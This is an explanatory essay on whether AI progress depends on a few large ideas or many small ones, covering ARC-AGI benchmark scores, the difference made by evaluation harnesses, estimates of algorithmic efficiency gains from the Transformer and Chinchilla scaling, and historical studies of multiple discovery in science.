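The best score at launch was 0.5 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. In a five-level game, a system would get that score by finishing only the easy first level, in three to four times as many moves as a person. Squaring therefore makes low scores look somewhat worse, but the models did fail at nearly everything.

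### How AI systems solved them

| Date | Test | System | Score | Main method or set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner | About 20% | Search through short programs |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Leading competition entry | 53.5% | Test-time training |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 24% | Synthetic puzzles and test-time training |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Reasoning model, no special software |
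| Mid-2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard harness |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |

The competition entries ran under tight limits on compute, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the big laboratories' models. Sources also differ slightly on the 2024 score. The 53.5 percent comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), while the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists 55.5 percent for the team MindsAI.

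For ARC-AGI-1, the critics were largely right. Between 2019 and 2024, developers scaled up pre-training enormously and raised scores on most other benchmarks. The resulting base models did poorly on Chollet's puzzles, and according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the latest base models still did poorly in March 2026. This is one of the clearest cases of an ability failing to improve while the abilities measured by other benchmarks improved greatly.

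Two changes in method overcame the obstacle. One was test-time training, in which a system briefly adjusts its weights using the examples in the puzzle it is solving. The other was the reasoning model, which OpenAI demonstrated with o1 and o3.

Neither change required anyone to start again. Reasoning models grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, which researchers discovered in 2022 when they got existing models to write out their steps. Researchers first used the technique on GPT-3 without changing the model, and OpenAI later built it into o1. In 2023, language models still needed another idea to solve ARC-AGI-1, but that idea was already in circulation.

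The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition combined synthetic puzzles with test-time training, and many of the leading systems also proposed, checked and revised their answers in a loop. These methods were mostly refinements of known techniques. Large reasoning models then also made substantial progress on the test. The claim that AI can overcome apparent barriers without a new paradigm fits ARC-AGI-2 much better than ARC-AGI-1.

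### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, both from 3 September 2026, come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes its moves back. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored 62.7 percent. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning and compressed long histories, which raised the score to 99.9 percent.

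The difference between the two scores is therefore not progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol had used the Standard harness. On that harness, the rise from Sol to Astra was from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still very large.

The 99.9 percent score is meaningful too. The adapter contains no strategies for these games, and human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points above its best Standard score. Its main remaining difficulty under the Standard harness was probably keeping track of its work, and fairly ordinary engineering was enough to fix that.

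The result also ruled out one candidate for the missing ability, which was exploring as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, the test's designers expected that AI systems might solve the games but would need far more exploration than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, Astra took on average 51.7 percent fewer moves per level than the human baseline. However, the 99.9 percent run works out to about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 per attempted game for a human tester before bonuses.

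It is hard to say how much of this gain came from scaling. Astra had recurrent depth, better handling of long sessions and presumably more training, and the published scores don't separate their effects. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, called the result "a meaningful step change", but that describes the size of the gain, not its cause. It would be a stretch to call Astra merely a bigger GPT-3 or to say that the gain on ARC-AGI-3 required one brilliant idea.

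### Do new paradigms continue the old trend?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that even if language models can't become AGI, AGI need not be far away. As long as language models keep improving with more compute, laboratories don't need to risk money on other approaches. If the models stop improving, he argues, laboratories will spend a few confused months trying existing proposals until one works, and progress will continue from where the old approach stalled. The best forecast would then be an extrapolation of the present trend, whether or not language models reach AGI.

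Alexander also points out that a new paradigm need not discard very much. Yann LeCun wants to replace language models but expects to keep deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and Marcus wants to combine it with something else. The laboratories would already have the chips, too. ChatGPT appeared five years after the Transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they wouldn't have to repeat it. (Alexander separately estimates how long the next big idea will take from the gaps between past ones.)

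ARC-AGI-1 fits this account well. Larger base models weren't solving its puzzles, but scores rose quickly once developers built an existing idea into their models.

Earlier history fits Alexander's argument less well. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules written by human specialists, stalled towards the end of that decade. Funding dried up, and deep learning did not take off until around 2010, a delay of about twenty years rather than a few months. Alexander could fairly reply that neural networks existed all that time and lacked only data and fast chips, which laboratories now have in abundance. But this reply works only if the next idea also exists already, and Deutsch thinks nobody has had it yet.

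In Alexander's account, laboratories change course when their results stop improving. But if benchmarks don't measure the missing ability, the results may keep improving and nobody will see a reason to change. Customers would probably complain, though, because a worker who can't learn on the job is worth a lot less. Alexander therefore has a strong reply to anyone who infers a long delay simply from the need for a new idea, but he has not shown that the delay will be short.

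### Why a saturated benchmark is weak evidence

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score close to the maximum. A system can score that high without having the ability the benchmark was built to measure.

One way to raise a model's score on a test is to train it on very similar problems. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones, millions of times. ARC Prize believes that this happened with its first two tests, whether deliberately or not. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the test's numbering of the colours, although the instructions had mentioned neither the test nor the numbering.

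A system may also solve the puzzle without firmly grasping the rule. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested this with five leading models from before Astra. They took 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and asked each model to use the rule in five other ways: write it as a program, recognise examples that broke it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from output to input. The three proprietary models solved 84 to 89 percent of the original puzzles. But the five models got all five extra tasks right on only 21 to 58 percent of puzzles, and on 1 to 8 percent of a set of 50 new puzzles.

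Some of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that passed each task 90 percent of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59 percent of the time. Beger and colleagues also mostly used low reasoning settings and had no formal human comparison. But the models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program, and multiplying probabilities doesn't explain that. On ARC-AGI-1, at least, a high score overstated what the models had learned.

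ARC-AGI-3 is harder to dismiss in this way because its 110 private games were designed to differ from its 25 public ones. But its games still have fixed rules and definite goals.

Low scores can also be misleading. On a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without special software and 97.1 percent with a harness that researchers had tailored to games of that kind. On another game, it scored zero with and without the harness. Aguilera Briones also worries that the tests may measure aptitude for a particular class of puzzle, in which case failing them would not show a lack of general intelligence.

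The way designers choose benchmarks adds to the problem. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and it makes a new test once systems have solved the old one. The record will therefore tend to show a very low first score, a rapid rise, and then another very low score on the next test. This pattern would appear whether AI were closing in on AGI or overcoming one narrow obstacle after another with no end in sight. Once scores reach the maximum, the benchmark also can't show whether progress is continuing.

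### Observations that would separate the two views

A controlled scaling experiment would be more informative than another leaderboard. A laboratory could train a series of models with the same method and increasing compute, then test an ability that has so far stayed flat, such as learning across a hundred related jobs. If that ability began to improve with scale alone, the critics would lose one of their best candidates for what is missing. If it stayed flat over a thousandfold increase in compute while everything else improved, they would have much better evidence than they do now. Base models' poor results on ARC-AGI-1 were already evidence of this kind, and correctly indicated that more pre-training alone would not be enough.

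First scores on new tests could also help show whether general ability is growing, if the designers chose the tasks without first checking what AI systems found difficult. Each new generation of models should start higher on tasks unlike anything in its training if general ability is growing. If developers are mostly adding separate skills, first scores should stay low and rise only after developers have had time to prepare. The tasks of Beger and colleagues would be useful here if the same people and models did all of them on unseen puzzles.

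If a model passed Deutsch's quantum gravity test, the result would be decisive at least against Deutsch's position. A failure would show very little, since no human physicist has passed the test either.

A real stall would test Alexander's view. If measured progress stopped for six months and then resumed at its old rate because laboratories had adopted an idea already in the literature, he would have been right about both the obstacle and the delay. If it stopped for five years despite ample money and chips, the most likely explanation would be that the necessary idea was not yet in the literature.

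## Has AI advanced through a few large ideas or many small ones?

Whether AI is likely to stall for lack of an idea depends partly on how it has advanced so far. If most of its progress came from thousands of small improvements, the field can probably get past the next obstacle with more of them, but if most came from two or three large ideas, a lot depends on whether somebody has another. Language models are a good test case because researchers can compare large and small ideas by how much compute each one saves.

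### Measuring an efficiency gain

A language model predicts text by giving a probability to each possible next token. Its error, which researchers call "loss", falls as it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. To measure the efficiency gain of a new method, researchers train models with the old and new methods and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss on unseen text. They count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. If the old method needs 10^18 FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10^17, the efficiency gain is fivefold.

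Researchers usually assume that gains multiply, so that a twofold gain and a threefold gain make a sixfold one. They therefore use logarithms to divide up the credit. If a 100-fold gain comes from two tenfold innovations, each gets half the credit. If it comes from a 50-fold innovation and a twofold one, the larger gets 85 percent.

### Estimates of a steady yearly rate

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of past models and estimated that methods had become about 2.83 times more efficient each year, which means the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 22,000-fold.

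Developers also used far more compute every year, so it is hard to tell from old results how much of the improvement came from better methods. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might make the estimated gain about ten times smaller.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. Then they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share a training recipe but differ in compute, so comparing them shows what compute does on its own. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among the best models of each period, capability also rose by 0.297 a year that compute could not explain. This gives

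yearly efficiency gain = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result could be anywhere from 1 (no progress at all) to 50, mostly because estimates of how much compute helps differ across the three Llama families.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists three other estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months, but argues that their agreement is misleading because two are about the cost of training a model and the third is about the cost of running one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

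Even an accurate yearly rate would not show how many ideas produced it. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, because they didn't have enough data to test this.

### What Gundlach and colleagues tested

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations behind the factor of 22,000. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters (weights), which is tiny by current standards. Then they ran ablations, swapping one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

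| Change | Efficiency gain | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Newer schedule for the size of weight adjustments | Under 1.05 | Ablation |
| Simpler normalisation (RMSNorm for LayerNorm) | 1.09 | Ablation |
| SwiGLU activation function for GeLU | 1.17 | Ablation |
| Rotary encoding of word order for sinusoidal | 1.44 | Ablation |
| AdamW training algorithm for SGD | 1.67 | Ablation |
| Normalising before each layer's calculation, not after | 1.87 | Ablation |
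| Mixture of experts (using only part of the network for each token) | About 2 | Earlier studies |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | Calculation for 2023 compute |
| Transformer for LSTM | 352 | Extrapolation to 2023 compute |

The sizes of the gains are very skewed. None of the ablations gave a twofold gain, and several gains were so small that they mattered only for the cost of chips.

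The small gains also added up to less than expected. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" by reversing four of the later changes at once, so that it resembled the original design of 2017. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the modern version would be 3.55 times more efficient, but it was only 1.33 times more efficient. (Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7.)

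The figure for LSTMs comes from a different experiment. LSTMs, or long short-term memory networks, were a leading design for language before the Transformer. They are recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They fitted each set of results with a curve of the form

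loss = 1.9 + A / C^α,

where C is compute and A is a constant. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times more compute removes about 19 percent of the reducible loss for a Transformer and 14 percent for an LSTM.

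Because of this difference, the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as the target loss falls. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so the later refinements seem to have helped by roughly the same factor at every size.

The other change whose value depended on scale was a rule for dividing compute between network size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger network. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers should increase network size and data in equal proportion. With ten times more compute, Kaplan's rule makes the network 5.4 times larger and uses 1.9 times more data, while the Chinchilla rule multiplies both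 by about 3.2. The two rules do about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but the Chinchilla rule's advantage grows for larger models. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed Kaplan's rule and then switched. For many models, it is unclear whether this happened.

Extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct from known innovations is 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72 percent of this gain and the Chinchilla rule for 16 percent, so these two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent. The larger estimate, 22,000-fold, is 6.5 times as high. If it is right and a long tail of small innovations makes up the difference, the two changes still account for about 72 percent of the total on the same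 scale.

### A gain that grows with compute

A scale-dependent improvement can look unimpressive in a small test. Suppose a new method's efficiency gain over the old one is

gain = (C / C0)^0.2,

where C is the compute spent on the new method and C0 is the amount at which the two methods do equally well.

| Compute | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| C0 / 1,000 | 0.25 |
| C0 | 1 |
| 100 × C0 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 × C0 | 10 |
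| 10,000,000,000 × C0 | 100 |

If a researcher tests the idea on a small machine, at a thousandth of C0, she will find that the old method does as well with a quarter of the compute, and she will probably drop the idea. At C0 the two methods perform equally. At 100 times C0 the new method gives a 2.5-fold gain, which looks like a good but ordinary refinement. If C0 is 10^16 FLOP, the gain reaches a hundredfold at 10^26 FLOP, a large laboratory's compute budget.

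She can do better by testing several sizes and checking whether the gain grows. But small errors in the exponent become very large errors in the forecast. If she measures 0.15 instead of 0.2, she will predict a gain of 32 at ten billion times C0, and if she measures 0.25 she will predict 316. Random variation between small training runs could easily produce an error of that size. (A lone discoverer may therefore need somebody else's computers to learn what she has found.)

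The exponent of 0.2 is not extravagant. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply about 0.39 for modern Transformers over LSTMs.

The same arithmetic can make one idea look like a steady stream of them, so a smooth curve of efficiency gains is poor evidence that many people are having good ideas. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. At that rate, the gain in the example would grow by 33 percent a year even if nobody invented anything after the first discovery. In a real case from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers becomes 63 percent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but shows no progress relative to ordinary Transformers because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

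### How far the small tests can be trusted

The factor of 352 is an extrapolation, because Gundlach and colleagues tested budgets around 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 budget was more than 100,000 times larger. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, holding the LSTM's performance at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. In a stricter version of this test, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the conclusion that gains were concentrated is much firmer than any of the totals.

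LSTMs may also have done badly because hardly anyone has worked out how to train large ones, while researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues tuned learning rates separately for each design and tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than the one-layer version, but they accept that better settings might exist. For example, the older training algorithm SGD long seemed much worse than Adam for Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

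The measure also misses some small improvements entirely. It doesn't count FlashAttention, for example, because FlashAttention saves time without changing the number of FLOP. It also leaves out techniques for spreading a training run over thousands of chips, though nobody could have trained a large Transformer in a reasonable time without them. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models, whose benefit Ho and Berg put at the equivalent of ten times more pre-training compute.

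Better data is perhaps the most important omission. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han compared the effect of improving the model, from GPT-2's recipe to OLMo-2's, with the effect of improving the training text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, while UltraFineWeb's compilers trained a classifier to select the text that would help a model most. Patel and Han say a "naive interpretation" would be that better data engineering produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024.

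This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' findings, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. Together, the two studies suggest one very large change in network design by 2017, followed by years in which most design changes mattered less than cleaning up the data. Data engineering looks much more like cumulative research, because it consists of many small improvements in extracting, deduplicating and filtering text.

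### Hanson's case for many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that we should expect AI to advance mostly in small steps. He set out his evidence around 2018 in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, where "lumpy" progress means progress that comes in a few large packages. Studies of innovation in general find that most of the value is in many small innovations. Hanson accepts that there are exceptions, such as nuclear weapons, but sees no good reason to think AI is one.

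Hanson was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects much more sudden progress. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without studying human games and still surpassed its predecessors. Hanson compared this to an earthquake, arguing that a single big one should only slightly change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, although two in a row would be stronger evidence.

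Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. A paper in *Science* had divided each article's citations by the average for its field and year. After this adjustment, most fields had nearly the same distribution, roughly a lognormal curve. Hanson reasoned that if machine learning were lumpier than other fields, a few of its papers should take an unusually large share of the citations. He expected they would not, but he did not present separate figures for recent machine learning.

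One weakness of the test, which Hanson himself raised, is that citations may follow a paper's rank in its field rather than the size of its contribution. The most important paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the next one or a hundred times better. Hanson thought this unlikely, but Gundlach and colleagues' table gives some reason to worry, since it is hard to imagine citations reflecting the difference between 1.17 and 352.

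Citations can also follow a similar distribution in every field and still be very unequal within each one. If that distribution is lognormal and the natural logarithm of citations has a standard deviation of one, for example, the top tenth of papers get about 39 percent of the citations and the bottom half get 16 percent.

Gundlach and colleagues' results count against Hanson's view as applied to training efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Most innovations were small, as he expected, but most of the value came from larger ones. He could fairly reply that the Transformer is a single, unusually large event. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he allowed that there are "a few bigger things" once in a while, and a study that started in 2018 would have missed the Transformer, the biggest one. Eleven years of a single technology is also a small sample from which to conclude that AI depends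 more on large innovations than chemistry does, since chemistry may have had comparably large ones.

How much an innovation helps depends on the scale at which it is used, which complicates the argument on both sides. At the smallest scale Gundlach and colleagues compared, all the tested improvements over the LSTM, including the Transformer, together gave a 7.9-fold gain. The Transformer's contribution became very large only because developers kept buying more chips. Its benefits arrived gradually, as Hanson would expect, although they came largely from one idea.

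### Does naming one big idea hide the refinements?

A natural objection is that "the Transformer" is a label for many pieces of work. The original design combined attention with existing techniques, such as layer normalisation and the Adam training algorithm, and other researchers have modified it since. On this view, giving the Transformer 72 percent of the credit attributes to one invention gains that also depended on many others.

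The Retro Transformer is a partial test of this. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four later refinements to the Transformer, its scaling exponent barely changed. If those refinements had made the design successful, removing them should have brought its scaling close to the LSTM's. At least for those four refinements, and at the sizes they trained, something close to the 2017 design already had the scaling advantage.

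The test can't rule out that refinements became essential later. Some of them mainly keep training stable, and a model of 29 million parameters may train well without a safeguard that a model a thousand times larger needs. If training would otherwise fail, a factor of 1.87 on a small model badly understates the refinement's importance. A commenter on Hanson's post said, similarly, that many of the improvements that led to the first nuclear bomb had no effect on the yield by themselves, but together raised it from zero to 22 kilotons.

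There is no correct way to divide the credit in such a case. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a modern car with the engine of a Model T. It might perform worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together, and anyone judging by that result would overrate the modern engine. For the same reason, replacing parts of a model with older versions one at a time can make each refinement look more valuable than it is. Based on the ablations, the modern Transformer should have been 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient in the combined test.

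The objection therefore counts against the claim that one idea was enough, but it does not show that the contributions were close to equal. Without the Transformer, dozens of laboratories would have been refining a design with a lower scaling exponent, and no number of fixed gains of 10 or 20 percent would have changed that exponent. They might have found another design that scaled as well, depending on how close other researchers were to one.

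### OpenAI's base models

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives another long record of progress. It reports the loss of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on internal code that OpenAI kept out of training. The post came out on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

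Pachocki reports losses, expressed as "log-perplexity", of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then 47 percent.

Loss fell unevenly. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, and further in an unreleased model. From this graph alone, one would conclude that AI advances in steps, with long waits between them.

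But other measures rose quickly during the flat stretch. METR's time horizon went from minutes for GPT-4 to hours for GPT-5. Ho and colleagues found that their combined capability score rose nearly twice as fast from about the spring of 2024, although their method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none. Much of the progress came from reasoning and other training after the first stage. Pachocki notes that letting a model reason greatly improves what it can do but does not lower its perplexity.

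OpenAI was also not simply making its base models larger. The news site Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. The company was short of chips and had found ways to improve its models with less compute. If a developer's methods become more efficient and it reaches the same loss with less compute, a graph of loss alone shows a flat line. To measure efficiency gains from OpenAI's series, one would need to know how much compute each model used.

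Part of the flat stretch may not be real. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures might not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. If the new tokens were 5 percent longer, an equally good model would have about 5 percent more loss per token. That would raise a loss of 0.91 to about 0.96 and hide more than half of an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, although Mowshowitz doubts it.

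Even the size of the recent drop is hard to judge, because the reducible share of OpenAI's loss is unknown. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains that, by the Chinchilla results, halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 90 times more compute. If the same relationship holds for OpenAI's code, going from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to using about 3 times more compute if all of the loss is reducible, 19 times more if the lowest possible loss is 0.5, and about 270 times more if the lowest is 0.65.

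Pachocki also says that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when, at a loss of about 0.76, they suddenly began to produce major results. Nobody had predicted that this would happen at that loss. A modest improvement in prediction may have taken the models past a threshold, although Mowshowitz cautions that many other things were improving at the same time. Either way, the sudden change in ability is not by itself evidence of a sudden new idea.

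OpenAI attributes the steep drop in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It does not say how much came from research and how much from compute, or how many ideas the research involved. The drop could have come from one scale-dependent improvement, from dozens of refinements that happened to be ready at the same time, or mainly from bigger training runs.

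## Do scientific discoveries depend on the people who make them?

Even if a few large ideas produce most of a field's progress, no one person is essential if somebody else would soon have had the same ideas. Historians and sociologists have argued for over a century about whether this is usually true. Some hold the heroic view that science advances through rare geniuses, and that without Newton or Einstein their discoveries would have come much later. Others argue that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, several capable people could make the same discovery. Their main evidence is multiple discovery, in which two or more people or groups independently discover the same thing. For example, Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection.

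### What the lists of multiple discoveries contain

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made at about the same time. They had searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901 (Kelly, 2010). They found five claimants to the steamboat and six to the electric railway, and asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" According to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on a single inventor.

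The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. After examining 264 multiples, he argued that all discoveries are multiples in principle, including "singletons", which have only one known discoverer. In the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary, Merton thought singletons were "merely forestalled multiples", which others would have discovered too if they hadn't stopped when somebody published first. Merton pointed out that scientists worry a lot about priority, which would make little sense if nobody else were close.

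He also cited Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished. *Classics in Historiography of Science* notes that other scientists later made the same discoveries. This is better evidence than most cases on the lists, because nobody could have borrowed from results Cavendish kept to himself.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, described a genius as the equivalent of many lesser scientists, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries. The physicist Lord Kelvin, for instance, made at least 32 discoveries that 30 other scientists, between them, also made independently. By this account, losing Kelvin would have delayed a lot of physics, but perhaps none of it for very long.

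Ogburn, Thomas and Merton collected multiples without counting the discoveries that only one person made, or those that nobody made. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often they do. Merton had already accepted part of this criticism. Historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed, so he thought discoveries were inevitable only under conditions that were "still poorly identified". He warned that a solution might be far from inevitable if funders allowed only one team to work on each problem.

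### When two discoveries count as the same

Compilers of these lists also had to decide what counts as the same discovery, and a loose enough description can make almost anything a multiple. Inventing the steamboat required making an engine drive a boat reliably, which not all the claimants managed. The anthropologist Leslie White overlooked this when he said that an ape could have invented the steamboat, since it only meant putting a boat and an engine together.

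Few people would deny that Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, though they approached it differently. It is harder to say whether X-rays had more than one discoverer. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895 while working with cathode rays, which many other physicists were also studying. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, recounts that two men in Pennsylvania had made X-ray pictures six years earlier and filed them away. William Crookes, who invented the type of tube involved, had noticed that photographic plates fogged near it, and he returned equipment to the manufacturer as defective. Several people therefore saw the effects of X-rays, but only Röntgen investigated them. Whether this was a multiple discovery depends on whether discovering an effect means seeing it or understanding it.

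Penicillin raises the same problem. Scientists had seen mould stop bacteria from growing about fifty years before Alexander Fleming did in 1928, but only Fleming's observation led to antibiotics.

A real discovery can look trivial once somebody has stated the problem. *Creativity in Science* (Simonton, 2004) describes how the AI pioneer Herbert Simon asked eight applied mathematicians over lunch for a smooth function that fitted some data. It had to be roughly linear at one end and exponential at the other. Within minutes, five of them found Max Planck's formula for the radiation of a hot body, which had helped to win him a Nobel Prize. Simon took this as evidence that discovery is ordinary problem-solving. But he had chosen the data, removed the physics and told his colleagues what kind of answer he wanted, so the experiment mainly shows that fitting the curve was the easy part of Planck's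 discovery.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to replace such judgements with a measurement. They searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers with a high disruption index, which is

D = (Ni − Nj) / (Ni + Nj + Nk).

Here Ni is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nj is the number that cite both, and Nk is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that later papers cite the new work but not the work it built on. If two high-scoring papers displaced the same older paper, Li and colleagues counted them as a multiple. They concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

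This is still a loose test of whether two papers made the same discovery, because they can displace the same predecessor while answering different questions. Li and colleagues found that disruptive papers shared a field with their most-cited reference 62 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent by chance, but a field can be as broad as molecular biology. One of their examples is the double helix, which they say was discovered independently by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling. Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data, so the two teams were hardly independent.

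The index is also fragile. According to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), one missing citation can move a paper's score from −1 to 1. The index can also miss a simultaneous breakthrough if one of the two papers cites the other.

### Multiple discovery as chance

A high rate of multiple discovery would not prove that discoveries are inevitable, because chance alone can produce one. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton made this argument in the late 1970s with a simple model. Suppose 100 scientists each have a 1 percent chance of making a certain discovery. On average one of them will make it, but sometimes nobody will and sometimes three will. If the scientists work independently, the number of finders roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k finders when the average is m:

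P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

The discovery happens if there is at least one finder, and it is a multiple if there are at least two. Among the discoveries that happen, therefore,

share of multiples = (1 − e^(−m) − m × e^(−m)) / (1 − e^(−m)).

For m = 1 this is (1 − 0.368 − 0.368) / (1 − 0.368) = 0.264 / 0.632, or about 42 percent. For m = 3 it is (1 − 0.050 − 0.149) / (1 − 0.050) = 0.801 / 0.950, or about 84 percent.

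| Average number of finders (m) | Ideas that nobody finds | Multiples among discoveries made |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 3% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% |

At m = 1, historians would find many multiples, even though scientists would have missed more than a third of the ideas within their reach. Singletons would still be more common than multiples, contrary to what Merton believed.

Merton's list is a reasonable test of the model because it includes the number of finders for each discovery. The predictions below are for 264 multiples with m = 1.

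| Number of finders | Merton's list | Poisson prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The model fits well up to four finders but fails badly beyond that. Li and colleagues found a long tail of this kind in Merton's list, Simonton's list of 1,434 multiples, a database of protein structures and their own citation data.

A likely explanation is that m varies from idea to idea. Half the field may be working on one discovery while nobody is looking for another. A single average would then be misleading, because ideas with a low m rarely become multiples and so are mostly missing from the lists.

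### How long losing the discoverer would delay a discovery

The counterfactual delay is how much later a discovery would have come without the person who made it. Suppose 20 groups are working on a problem, and each would find the answer once in 40 years on average. The first find then takes 40/20 years on average, or 2 years. If the group that was about to succeed disappears, the other 19 need another 40/19 years on average, or about 2.1. With only two groups, the first find takes 20 years on average, and losing the group that was about to succeed delays the discovery by another 40.

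In general, if n groups would each need T years on average, then

- average time to the first find = T / n
- average delay from losing the finder = T / (n − 1).

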